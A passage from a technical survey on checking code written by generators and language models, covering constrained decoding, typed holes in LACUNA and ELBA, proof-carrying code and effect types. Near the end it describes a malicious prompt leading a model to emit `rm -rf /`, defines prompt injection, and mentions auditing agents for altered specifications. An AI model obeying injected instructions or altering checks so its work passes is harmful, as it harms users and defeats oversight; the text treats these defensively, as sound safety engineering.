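where `r` is a cell that holds 0. Then `u` gives 1, but `u; u` runs the code twice and gives 2. To prove that two fragments are interchangeable, it is therefore enough to try every value for an ordinary variable, but a code variable requires trying every program of the right type, including those with side effects.

Full abstraction does not provide an algorithm for deciding whether two programs are interchangeable. A program can have infinitely many traces, and for a language with recursion no procedure can decide this in every case, so someone still has to find the proof.

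### Opaque and inspectable code

MetaOCaml's code is *opaque* in the sense that a generator can combine pieces of code and run them but can't take them apart. Squid, a staging library for Scala, and Moebius, a research language with contextual types, make code *inspectable*. A program can compare code with a pattern and extract its parts. In MetaOCaml notation, which doesn't actually allow this, a test for additions would be

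```
let is_sum c =
  match c with
  | .<.~a + .~b>. -> true
  | _ -> false
```

Contextual types are useful here because pattern matching on a function's code exposes the function's variable. If the pattern `.<fun x -> .~body>.` matches code of type `(int -> int) code`, then `body` is open code that may contain `x`, and its type should be `[x : int] int`.

Letting programs inspect code invalidates equalities that hold for opaque code. Kiselyov and Yallop explain that the code of `1 + 2` can mean either the number 3 or the text `1+2`. If programs can only run code, only the number matters, and Berger and Tratt show that the code of `1 + 2` and the code of `3` are indistinguishable. With `is_sum`, however, `.<1 + 2>.` gives true and `.<3>.` gives false, so a compiler that simplified `1 + 2` inside a bracket would change the program's result. Berger and Tratt add that in a language that can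 print code, even the names of bound variables matter, and they consider it unclear how to design a logic for such a language. Erasure also fails, because an unstaged program can examine only the number 3.

In return, a program can check the structure of code before running it. For example, it could reject any code that contains `let rec`, which would exclude `endless`. This would also exclude correct recursive functions, and it wouldn't guarantee termination, because an OCaml program can also loop by storing a function in a cell and calling it from there. A search for `Sys.remove` would catch `cleanup` but could miss this version:

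```
let f = Sys.remove in .<f "results.csv">.
```

The quoted code contains the function as a value from an earlier stage, and a function value may have no source text to examine. A reliable structural check would have to reject persistent functions or accept only those on a list.

Opaque code is better when someone will prove the generator correct, because the proof can use the ordinary equations inside brackets. Inspectable code is more useful when the code comes from an unknown source and its structure is the only evidence about it.

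### Who writes the specification and who proves it

OCaml infers code types, so they take the programmer little effort. With dependent types, the programmer has to decide which sizes matter and write them down, and the type checker has to establish when two sizes are equal. It can show that `2 + 3` equals `5` by evaluation, but showing that `n + m` equals `m + n` for unknown `n` and `m` generally takes a proof by induction, which the programmer often has to supply.

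Program logics can specify much more but require more work. Berger and Tratt's proof for a one-line generator that turns a number into code takes 15 steps, even with trivial ones left out. Part of this work is mechanical. They give an algorithm that computes, for any program in their language, a pair of formulas that characterize what the program does when it terminates. But someone still has to prove that these formulas imply the intended specification, and this can require arbitrary facts about numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general.

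Erasure takes the least work when an unstaged program already exists, because nobody has to write a specification. Testing is easy to automate because a computer can run the original and generated programs on many inputs and compare the results, but it covers only those inputs. For a guarantee about all inputs, the programmer either proves termination, as Inoue and Taha do, or uses a language like those of Tan and Wei. Tan and Wei had to write the proofs only once for each language, in about 10,000 lines of Lean for the one without mutable cells and 12,000 for the one with them. Programmers who accept the restrictions get the guarantee from the type checker.

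A proof assistant checks the proof in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. But it can't determine whether the specification expresses what the programmer wanted. The specification of `power` above, for example, is about mathematical integers. On a 64-bit machine, OCaml's largest integer is 2⁶² − 1, so a correct power function for exponent 62 returns a negative number when applied to 2. Before proving an OCaml version correct, someone has to decide whether to exclude such inputs or specify the result that OCaml gives.

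## Where a check can stand when a language model writes the code

The type of `spower` guarantees that every program it can write is well-typed. A language model is also a generator, but its type is

```
model : string -> string
```

A language model takes a prompt and returns text. The text may be a correct program, a program that calls a nonexistent function, or a refusal, and all three have the same type.

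Declaring the type `string -> int code` instead wouldn't help, because the output would still be unchecked text. Testing the model is also weak evidence that its next program will work. A model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a faulty one on another.

Any guarantee therefore has to come from a check outside the model. The check can apply to a typed generator, to each token or to each finished program. A *token* is the short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model adds at each step.

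| Where the check stands | When the verdict comes | What it covers | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a typed generator | before the generator runs | every program it could write | the type checker, the functions that build code, the compiler |
| On each token | while the model is writing | every program the model finishes under the check | the test for unfinished programs |
| On each finished program | after writing, before running | that one program | the checker |

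Users do not have to trust the model in any of these cases, but checking only the output gives them a weaker guarantee. `spower` produces a well-typed program whenever it terminates, whereas a check on a model's output can only reject bad programs. A system that runs only programs that pass the check will never run an ill-typed one, however poor the model, but it may end up with no program to run.

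### Letting the model choose typing rules

A language model can work inside a typed generator if it stops writing text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TyFlow*, trained models to produce a sequence of typing rules, from which a separate system builds the program. Suppose the task is to apply the identity function to `true`. The system starts from the goal `· ⊢ p : t`, where both the program `p` and its type `t` are unknown. Generation then goes as follows:

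1. The model picks the rule for function calls. The program must now have the form `p1 p2`, where `p1` is a function and `p2` is a suitable argument.
2. For `p1`, the model picks the rule for functions, which gives `fun (x : t1) -> p3`.
3. For `p3`, it picks the rule for variables and fills in the details. The function is now `fun (x : bool) -> x`.
4. The argument `p2` must therefore be a `bool`, and the model supplies `true`.

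The system discards any choice that doesn't fit the current goal. If the goal requires an integer and the model picks a variable of type `bool`, that attempt ends. A complete sequence of choices is also a proof that the program is well-typed. Huang and colleagues proved that every finished program has a type and that every well-typed program can be produced by some sequence of choices. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's weights, because the model only supplies inputs to a typed generator, much as a user supplies the exponent to `spower`.

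Huang and colleagues tried this with two small models, of 220 million and 2 billion parameters. One test language was SuFu, a functional language with little existing code to learn from. With ordinary text generation, 61% of the larger model's SuFu programs failed to compile. When generation followed typing rules, none did, and the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 29% to 43%. On a subset of Java, compilation failures fell from 15% to 3%. The programs that still failed broke rules outside the implemented type system, such as Java's ban on unreachable code.

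The SuFu test had only 58 tasks, and nobody has shown that the method works for large models. The method also requires retraining the model and writing down the typing rules of the whole target language.

### Checking finished code without trusting its author

Operating systems faced the problem of untrusted code long before language models. An application may want to see only certain network packets, for example, and it is fastest to let the application put its own filter inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. But a faulty filter there could read or damage anything in memory. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the application send a proof along with its code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method in 1997:

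1. The party that will run the code publishes a *safety policy*, which specifies the permitted operations and what must be true when the code starts and returns.
2. The author writes the code and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The recipient computes a logical formula from the code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The recipient checks that the proof really proves this formula. If it does, the code can run at full speed with no further checks.

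For an instruction that reads memory at address `r + n`, the formula includes the condition that the code may read that address. For a loop, the author also has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass. In Necula's example, a hand-written assembly function that sums the numbers in a list, this statement is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer.

If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula changes and the old proof normally no longer fits. If it still fits, the altered code is safe too, so the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the code. The recipient does have to trust the policy, the program that computes the formula and the proof checker, whose core is a couple of pages of code. The policy in the example guarantees only that the function reads valid memory and returns an integer, so a function that always returned 0 could satisfy it.

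Type checking is a simple form of the same method, in which the checker can work out the proof from the program. For stronger properties, the program's author must supply a proof, which is much harder to find than to check. Necula doubted that his way of finding proofs would scale to realistic programs and hoped compilers would produce the proofs instead.

Language models can now write machine-checked proofs as well. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof showing that a compiler step preserves the meaning of terminating programs. People guided the agent and reviewed the result. Nobody has to trust the model because, as *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) points out, a wrong or misleading proof fails the check. *Agentic Interpretation*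 (2026) adds that this works only for questions with a formal test. There may be no such test for whether an external parser is safe to use, for example.

### Checking each token

Checking only finished programs can waste a lot of work, since the model may make a mistake in the first line and then write a hundred more lines. *Constrained decoding* checks each token before adding it. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it rejects unfinished programs. The check has to determine whether the text so far, called a *prefix*, can still grow into a permitted program.

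*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. The prefix `1+2` can still become a correct answer, such as `1+221`, even though 2 is even. The prefix `1+2+` can't become a correct answer, so the check must reject the second plus sign.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, apply the method to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types. Their system repeats these steps:

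1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The system picks a token at random according to these probabilities.
3. It tests whether the prefix, with this token added, can still become a well-typed program.
4. If so, it adds the token. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks again, without having to run the model a second time.
5. It accepts the token that ends the text only if the program is complete and well-typed.

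Since every step leaves a prefix that can still be completed, any program that reaches the end is well-typed.

One of their examples is a function that should test whether a text contains an integer. The model has written this much:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

A partial parser reads the prefix one character at a time. It records the variables in scope, their types and the type that the current position requires. Here `num` is a number, but `parseInt` requires a string as its first argument. The following table shows five ways to continue.

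| Next text | Syntax check | Type check | Reason for the type check's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | there is no variable called `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | the first argument is a number |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | the first argument is now a string |

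Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With the type check, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

The difficult part is deciding that the prefix ending in `num` is acceptable, although it has a number where a string belongs. The system searches for operations that turn a `number` into a `string`. Here, accessing the method `.toString` gives the function type `() => string`, and calling it gives a `string`. The search could go on forever because some methods lead to ever more complicated function types, so Mündler and colleagues cut it off at types that rarely occur in practice.

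As a result, their constraint is *sound*, meaning it lets through only well-typed programs, but it isn't *complete*, because it rejects some well-typed programs too. It also doesn't support some parts of TypeScript.

"Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models" tested six openly available models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with tests. When the models wrote functions from descriptions or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking would have removed less than a tenth of these errors. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, with relative increases of 3.5% for writing and 5% for translation, though it rose 37% for repairing programs that didn't compile. Generation typically took 39% to 52% longer with the constraints.

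Some errors remained because a model can fail to finish. In one case CodeLlama tried to call `.sort` on a number. The check steered it to `.toString`, and it then kept adding string operations until it ran out of time.

### Why a second experiment found the opposite

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same TypeScript constraint on the same six models. They used three temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses tokens, and repeated every run ten times. All six models did the HumanEval tasks, and the weakest and strongest also did MBPP, producing about 104,000 programs in total.

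Models solved significantly more tasks without constraints in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. At temperature 0.1, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them. Constraints helped some weaker models write code that compiles, but the share of Qwen's programs that compiled fell from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because the model never finished writing some of them.

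The two experiments applied the constraint differently. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely and kept every program that compiled. They used the constraint only for a second attempt at the others, to imitate a constraint that supports all of TypeScript. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so this procedure could not lower the score. A second attempt without constraints would probably have rescued some programs too. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint from the start, so it could also spoil programs that would have been correct.

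One HumanEval task shows how this happens. The function has to count even and odd palindromes, and a model without constraints wrote

```
if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;
```

and defined `isPalindrome` further down. TypeScript allows this, but the constraint doesn't support functions defined after their use. It let the model write `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` begins that way, and then rejected everything except `isNaN`. The resulting program was well-typed and wrong. Such cases are common. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote freely and that compiled, the constraint would have rejected 982.

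Training the model to write code that the constraint accepts reversed part of the drop in score. Qwen's score with the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the retrained model reached without the constraint.

Biagiola and colleagues tested completeness directly on TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is simple enough for a complete syntax check. They compared this check with versions that forbid one optional feature. The numbers below are the percentages of documents that exactly matched the reference answer.

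| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No comments | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar raised the score of the smallest model by 54% and that of Qwen-2.5-32B by 2.5%. Forbidding comments made no difference. Forbidding the space in `foo = 1`, which doesn't affect what a document can express, lowered the largest model's score by 97%, and most of its attempts ran out of time. The effect of a constraint therefore depends on how often the model would have used the forbidden feature, not on how much of the language the constraint removes.

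### Tests on newer models

The six models in the TypeScript experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models make fewer type errors, so a constraint has fewer to prevent. In the TOML test, Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, a 2026 model, gained nothing from the complete grammar and lost the most from an incomplete one.

Newer models can still benefit from having the grammar enforced when the language is unfamiliar. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports large gains on tasks in Bython, a little-used variant of Python with braces, even for a GPT model with 20 billion parameters. But an existing tool for enforcing the grammar was so slow that runs with 16 programs at a time hadn't finished after 24 hours.

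In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested models up to Qwen3.5-27B on reasoning tasks rather than code. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Requiring an answer of exactly four letters raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9%, with the same prompt and reasoning.

They also proved when a constraint can't hurt. Let Z₁ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at the first step, Z₂ the total at the second, and so on. Removing the forbidden tokens divides the probability of each permitted token by this total, so for a correct answer that the constraint allows

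```
P(answer, constrained) = P(answer, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ)
```

Z is never greater than 1, so the constraint never makes this answer less likely unless it forbids the answer, in which case the answer's probability falls to zero. Nguyen and colleagues require that the constraint not exclude the correct answer. They call this condition soundness, but in the terms used here it is completeness.

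A programming task has many correct answers, and the formula applies to each one separately. In the palindrome task, programs that define `isPalindrome` first become at least as likely as before, and programs that define it later become impossible. An incomplete constraint does harm when the model was much more likely to write the correct programs it rules out than the ones it allows.

### Lenient on tokens, strict at the end

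Nagy and colleagues note that for well-typed code, no test on prefixes can be both sound and complete. Biagiola and colleagues recommend keeping soundness, because the guarantee depends on it, and reducing incompleteness as far as possible.

The guarantee can instead come from a final check on the finished program. The algorithm of Nagy and colleagues checks the program again before returning it. They prove that if this final check is sound, every program the algorithm returns is correct in the required sense, even if the token check is not sound. The token check can then be complete, meaning that it never rules out a good program, but the model sometimes runs into a dead end. For example, a pure syntax check would let through `parseInt(num, 10)`, and only the final check would catch the mistake.

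The TOML results suggest that a lenient check is still useful. The complete grammar improved Qwen-2.5-32B's score even though it can't detect duplicate keys, which caused 66 of the 102 errors in 1,000 documents the model wrote without constraints.

Even a complete token check can lead to worse programs than discarding ill-typed programs and generating new ones, although Huang and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent in their comparison. Suppose a model begins a program with `A` 90% of the time and with `B` 10% of the time. After `A`, only 1% of its programs are well-typed, and after `B` all of them are. If the system discards ill-typed programs and tries again, about 92% of the programs it accepts begin with `B`, and it needs about nine attempts for each. A token check allows `A` because a valid continuation exists, and then forces the model into that continuation. As a result,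 90% of the programs begin with `A` and continue in a way that the model would rarely produce without the check.

It therefore makes sense to let a strong model write freely, check the finished program, and use a token check only after a failure, as Mündler and colleagues did in their experiment. Token checks also need the model's probabilities, and Mündler and colleagues point out that commercial services generally did not provide these in full in 2025. Providers can build in their own constraints, and some already did for data formats. A check on the finished program needs only the text, so a programmer can apply it to the output of any model.

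## Type-checking a model's code against the place it will fill

To check a program, a type checker needs to know what type the program should have. When a model's code will fill a gap in a larger program, the surrounding code determines that type. In `.<fun x -> .~(...) + 1>.`, for example, the code that fills the gap must produce an integer and may use `x`. A gap is called a *typed hole* when the type checker can work out the required type and the available names.

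### Typed holes in an editor

Hazel is a programming environment that treats every unfinished part of a program as a typed hole. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, connected it to GPT-4. In their main example, a programmer is building a small painting app and has written this much of one function:

```
let update: (Model, Action) -> Model = ?? in
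```

The hole is `??`. The function should take the app's current state and a user action, and return the new state. The definitions of `Model` and `Action` are in another file, and without them GPT-4 invented actions such as `Undo` that the app didn't have.

Blinn and colleagues therefore used Hazel's type checker to build the prompt. The prompt included the type of the hole and the definitions of `Model`, `Action` and any types they in turn depend on. It also listed up to ten existing values and functions that could help produce a value of the required type, such as `clearGrid : Grid -> Grid`. Hazel then checked GPT-4's code in the hole and sent back any errors, for at most two rounds.

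They tried five apps, 20 times each, and counted the percentage of tests that the resulting code passed:

| Added to the prompt | No error messages | Up to two rounds of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Functions only | 0 | 0 |
| Type definitions only | 12 | 34 |
| Type definitions and functions | 48 | 76 |
| All the app's code | 54 | 79 |

Error messages helped only when the model also had the type definitions. They helped less in TypeScript, in which GPT-4 was far more proficient than in Hazel, raising the score from 73% to 80%. These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current agent can open other files itself.

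In Hazel, a programmer sees the suggested code, with any remaining errors marked, and decides whether to accept it. An agent often runs code that nobody has read, so that code has to pass the type check before it runs.

### Typed holes in a running program

LACUNA, from the Swiss university EPFL, moves the hole into a program that is already running. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, extend Scala 3 with this function:

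```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

`T` is the type of the result, and `task` describes in ordinary language what the code should do. One of their examples is much like this:

```
var balance: Int = 100
val left = agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

In Scala, `var` declares a variable that can change and `val` one that can't. When execution reaches the call, LACUNA sends a prompt to the model with

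- instructions to reply with a Scala expression,
- the required type, `Int`,
- the source code around the call, with a placeholder at the hole,
- the names and types of the variables available there, and
- the task.

The model replies with text, which a compiled program can't normally run as part of itself. The compiler has finished by then, and its record of which variables were in scope where is gone. LACUNA solves this in five steps:

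1. *Rewrite.* When the compiler first processes the program, it adds three things to each `agent` call: the variables in scope, the required type and the text of the surrounding code.
2. *Splice.* Once the model has replied, LACUNA parses the reply and inserts it at the placeholder in the surrounding code.
3. *Recompile.* A fresh run of the same compiler, with the same settings, checks the combined code.
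4. *Extract.* If the code compiles, the compiler puts it into a method, and LACUNA loads this method into the running program.
5. *Evaluate.* The program calls the method with the current values of its variables. The result becomes the value of the `agent` call.

If the third step fails, LACUNA adds the compiler's error messages to the prompt and queries the model again. After a set number of failed attempts, the call throws an exception, which the program can catch. A variant named `agentSafe` returns the error messages as an ordinary value instead.

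The model can use any function in scope at the hole as a tool, and the compiler checks each call. The programmer doesn't have to describe the tools separately, which most agent frameworks require.

### A rejected snippet changes nothing

Suppose the model replies to the request above with

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line subtracts 50. The last line determines the result, which is a string such as `remaining: 50`, but the call requires an `Int`. The compiler rejects the whole snippet before any of it runs, so `balance` is still 100 and the model can try again without subtracting twice. Python's `exec` would run the subtraction before anything detected the wrong result.

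This protection covers only errors that the compiler finds. If the last line were `balance / 0`, the snippet would compile, subtract 50 and then fail, leaving `balance` at 50. The same can happen when a snippet contains its own `agent` call, because the model writes the inner code only after the outer snippet has started to run.

### Early type, late check

An `agent` call resembles an escape because the compiler knows the required type and the available names in advance. It also resembles `run` because it compiles and executes code while the program is running. But MetaOCaml checks code before the generator runs, and LACUNA can't check a snippet until the model has written it.

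The compiler still checks the rest of the program in advance, assuming that the call returns an `Int`. LACUNA never returns anything else, so a reply from the model can't cause a type error in the surrounding code, though it can cause an exception.

In the notation of contextual types, the model has to write code of type

```
[balance : int ref] int
```

The full type also lists everything else in scope. LACUNA checks the code against this type, supplies the real `balance` and runs the code immediately. Every variable in scope already has a value at that point, so the problem of running open code doesn't arise. The program never stores the code as a value, so the code can't end up in a scope where its variables are unbound.

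### ELBA and its soundness claim

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, apply the same idea to Haskell. Their system, ELBA, provides a function with the type

```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the definitions that the generated code may use, and `t` is the required type, which Haskell usually infers. ELBA prompts the model for a program, type-checks it and runs it in a Haskell interpreter. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model, as LACUNA does. Unlike LACUNA, it doesn't give the code access to the variables around the call. The programmer instead passes data as text in the prompt.

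Haskell's types also record side effects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a public calculator whose `agent` call has type `Int`. A malicious user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial, and the model writes

```
do system "rm -rf /"; return (factorial 5)
```

In Haskell, any code that runs a shell command has an `IO` type, so this program doesn't have type `Int` and ELBA rejects it. But in OCaml, `Sys.command "rm -r data"` is an ordinary `int`.

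Zhou and colleagues claim that if a language enforces a property for all well-typed programs, the property also holds for a whole application that contains `agent` calls. An appendix states this formally. Let L be the language without `agent`. A *trace* is the sequence of tool calls with visible side effects that a program makes in one run, and `traces(e)` is the set of traces that program `e` can produce. A statement P is a *type system property* for type `t` if

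```
⊢ e : t   implies   P(traces(e))
```

for every program `e` in L. For `Int`, P could be "no trace contains a tool call". The theorem is that every type system property of L still holds after adding `agent` to the language.

The proof turns an application with `agent` calls into an ordinary program:

1. Replace each `agent` call in `e` with a function written in L. This function asks the model for a program, type-checks it and evaluates it.
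2. If the generated program contains `agent` calls, replace those in the same way. Each call has a depth limit, calls inside its generated code have a lower limit, and a call with limit 0 returns nothing, so this process ends.
3. The result is a program in L with the same type and the same traces as `e`.
4. P holds for this program, because it is a well-typed program in L. It therefore holds for `e` too.

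The argument's most important assumption is that L already has a function `eval` that type-checks a syntax tree and evaluates it. `agent` is then little more than `eval` applied to a syntax tree from the model, so the main difficulty is showing that P holds for a language with `eval`, which isn't automatic. For example, adding `run` to Davies's calculus of open code would have let programs execute unbound variables. ELBA avoids this problem by checking generated code against only the listed definitions. But if the existing proof about a Haskell library covers a language without `eval`, someone has to extend it before the theorem applies.

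The theorem also treats the model as a function that always gives the same reply to the same input, which real models usually don't do. This assumption makes no difference to properties of single runs, such as "no run deletes a file". If the calls in a run are numbered and the number is part of the input, some function gives exactly the replies the model gave in that run. The assumption matters for properties that compare runs. An ordinary Haskell expression of type `Int` gives the same number every time, but `agent defs "pick a number"` may not. Zhou and colleagues suggest storing the model's replies and reusing them when such properties are needed.

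Traces contain only tool calls, not calls to the model. In Haskell, a function that contacts a server would normally have an `IO` type, but the result of `agent` has the plain type `t`. If the model runs on another company's servers, a program of type `Int` could therefore send customer data there in a prompt. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and a rule against data leaving the machine would need a definition of traces that includes prompts.

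A smaller mismatch is that `agent` in the appendix returns an optional value, which is empty if the model's code fails the check, while the real function returns a plain `t` and throws an error after too many failures. This is easy to fix in Haskell, where an expression of any type can throw an exception. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function hides side effects from the type, so the calculator is safe only if the compiler restricts generated code to Safe Haskell, a subset without such functions.

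Under these assumptions, the proof works for properties of single runs. It establishes nothing about a program's return value except its type. Zhao and colleagues prove no comparable theorem for LACUNA. They rely on the ordinary Scala compiler to check the generated code together with the code around it, and they support this with roughly 400 test cases. Each case combines a program with a snippet that LACUNA should either run correctly or reject, and all passed.

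### What the check costs in practice

Zhao and colleagues first tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions to be answered from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 27.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 26.2%, and GPT-5.4 mini, set to low reasoning effort, 9.2%. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the snippets DeepSeek wrote. DeepSeek needed 0.7 retries per question on average, and two thirds of the questions needed none.

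The paper concludes from this that type-checking doesn't reduce accuracy, but the experiment can't show that because it didn't include a run of the same agent without the check.

The evaluation on a second benchmark, τ²-bench, does compare LACUNA's agent with an ordinary one. The benchmark simulates customer service conversations in which the agent has to look up and change records. The ordinary agent calls one tool at a time through the model provider's interface, while LACUNA's agent writes Scala code that calls the same tools. The table gives the percentage of the 392 tasks that each agent solved.

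| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.8 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Airline | 70.0 | 75.5 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| Telecom | 88.6 | 100.0 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Telecom workflow | 83.3 | 95.4 | 24.6 | 21.1 |
| All | 76.0 | 90.0 | 29.1 | 33.2 |

With DeepSeek, LACUNA scored 76.0%, which is 14 points, or about 55 tasks, below the baseline agent. It failed more than twice as many tasks as the baseline did. Each task ran only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the score as "on par with the baseline agent".

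The cause is less clear. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail snippets, and each retail task needed about seven retries. For the weaker Gemini model, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecom. Yet Gemini scored almost nine points lower writing Scala than calling tools in retail, and less than one point lower in telecom, where both scores were very low. So rejections can't be the whole explanation. Writing Scala may also be harder for these models than calling tools, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that Scala is less common than Python in the models' training data. Testing an agent that writes Scala without the type check would help separate the two effects.

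Zhao and colleagues deliberately used small, cheap models. Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on simulated office tasks with stronger ones: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. These models averaged 0.13 retries per run and failed to produce well-typed code within the limit in only 7 of 2,688 runs. The two studies used different tasks and languages, but retries seem to add little overhead for a strong model.

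### Well-typed code that does the wrong thing

The compiler would accept this reply to the earlier request:

```
balance += 50
balance
```

A snippet that adds 50 instead of subtracting it still type-checks, because the result is an `Int`. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A well-typed snippet can use the wrong algorithm, call the wrong tool or return a plausible but incorrect value. Retries don't help with these errors, because LACUNA retries only when the compiler rejects the code.

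As a next step, they propose giving holes *refinement types*. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition that its values must meet. Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026), in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, have added such types to an experimental version of the Scala compiler, where `{r: Int with r > 0}` is the type of positive integers. The condition can also mention other variables. For the balance, a programmer could write

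```
val before = balance
val left = agent[{r: Int with r == before - 50}](
  "subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

The extra variable `before` is necessary because a condition may not mention a `var`. Otherwise a later change to `balance` could make a true condition false. LACUNA doesn't yet support holes like this, but the published rules show how the compiler would treat four possible replies:

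| Reply | Does what the user asked | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| `balance += 50; balance` | no | no |
| `balance -= 50; balance` | yes | no |
| `before - 50` | no | yes |
| `balance = before - 50; before - 50` | yes | yes |

The compiler rejects the first two replies because each returns the current value of a `var`, and the compiler can prove nothing about that value. The third reply returns 50 but leaves the balance at 100. It passes because the condition applies only to the result, and subtracting the money is a side effect.

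The model could fix the second reply by ending it with `balance.runtimeChecked`, which tests the condition at run time and throws an exception if it is false. But this test runs after the program has changed the balance, so a failed test no longer leaves everything as it was.

Even without mutable variables, the compiler can't prove every true condition. To keep compilation fast, Bovel and colleagues wrote a solver of about 600 lines. It combines known equations, simplifies sums and can conclude `a < c` from `a < b` and `b < c`. It has no general method for linear arithmetic, so it fails on several test programs that earlier tools could verify. An agent would therefore have more of its correct code rejected. A stronger solver would accept more of it, but its checks would be slower and less predictable.

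Some incorrect code can also get through. The solver assumes that every function in a condition terminates and has no side effects, but the compiler doesn't enforce this. Code that never finishes has every refinement type, since the condition applies only to a value that the code returns. An unchecked cast, written `.asInstanceOf`, lets a program skip the condition. Bovel and colleagues proved their type system sound in Rocq, but only for a core language without side effects, and the proof doesn't cover the solver.

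Users of F*, a language with dependent types and a much stronger prover, already give agents specifications of this kind. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* reports that experts wrote dependently typed interfaces, which agents then had to satisfy in a change of 253 commits across hundreds of files. F* has its own ways to skip a proof, `assume` and `admit`, but a compiler setting can turn any use of them into an error.

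A person still has to audit the result. In the guide's example, an agent must write a function that reverses a list and prove it correct. The auditor checks that the agent hasn't changed the given definitions and signatures, and that `rev`, the function used in the specification, does reverse a list. One test is to prove that `rev [1;2;3]` equals `[3;2;1]`.

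## Limiting which files, tools and data generated code can reach

A result type restricts what code returns, but in most languages it doesn't restrict what else the code does. OCaml gives a shell command that deletes a directory the ordinary type `int`. With ordinary Scala types, a LACUNA hole of type `Int` would accept code that deletes a file and then returns 7. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish the shape of an action from its *authority*, meaning the side effects it may have and the data it may use.

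A model could write such code by mistake or because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or file and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The systems in this section limit what the model's code can do if an attacker misleads the model, but they don't try to prevent that from happening.

### Effect types

In Haskell, code that deletes a file has an `IO` type and can't be used where an `Int` is required. But code of type `Int` can't read a file or search a database either, so an agent restricted to it can only calculate. An *effect type* can permit some side effects and exclude the rest.

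Zhou and colleagues illustrate this in ELBA with an agent that compiles a bibliography. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Slightly simplified, the programmer's library offers three functions:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI is an identifier for a publication. `BibIO t` is the type of a computation that may use these three functions and then produces a `t`. The `agent` call has type `BibIO ()`, where `()` means that it returns nothing of interest. The model could write

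```
do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   appendToBibFile bib
```

which looks up the first search result and adds it to the file. It could also write ordinary Haskell code to sort the results or filter them by year.

Suppose the model invents an entry and tries to save it with Haskell's standard `writeFile`, which produces an `IO ()`. All steps of a `do` block must have the same effect type, and the library offers no way to turn `IO` into `BibIO`, so the program fails to type-check wherever the call appears. Code from a nested `agent` call is restricted in the same way, because it must also fit into a `BibIO` program.

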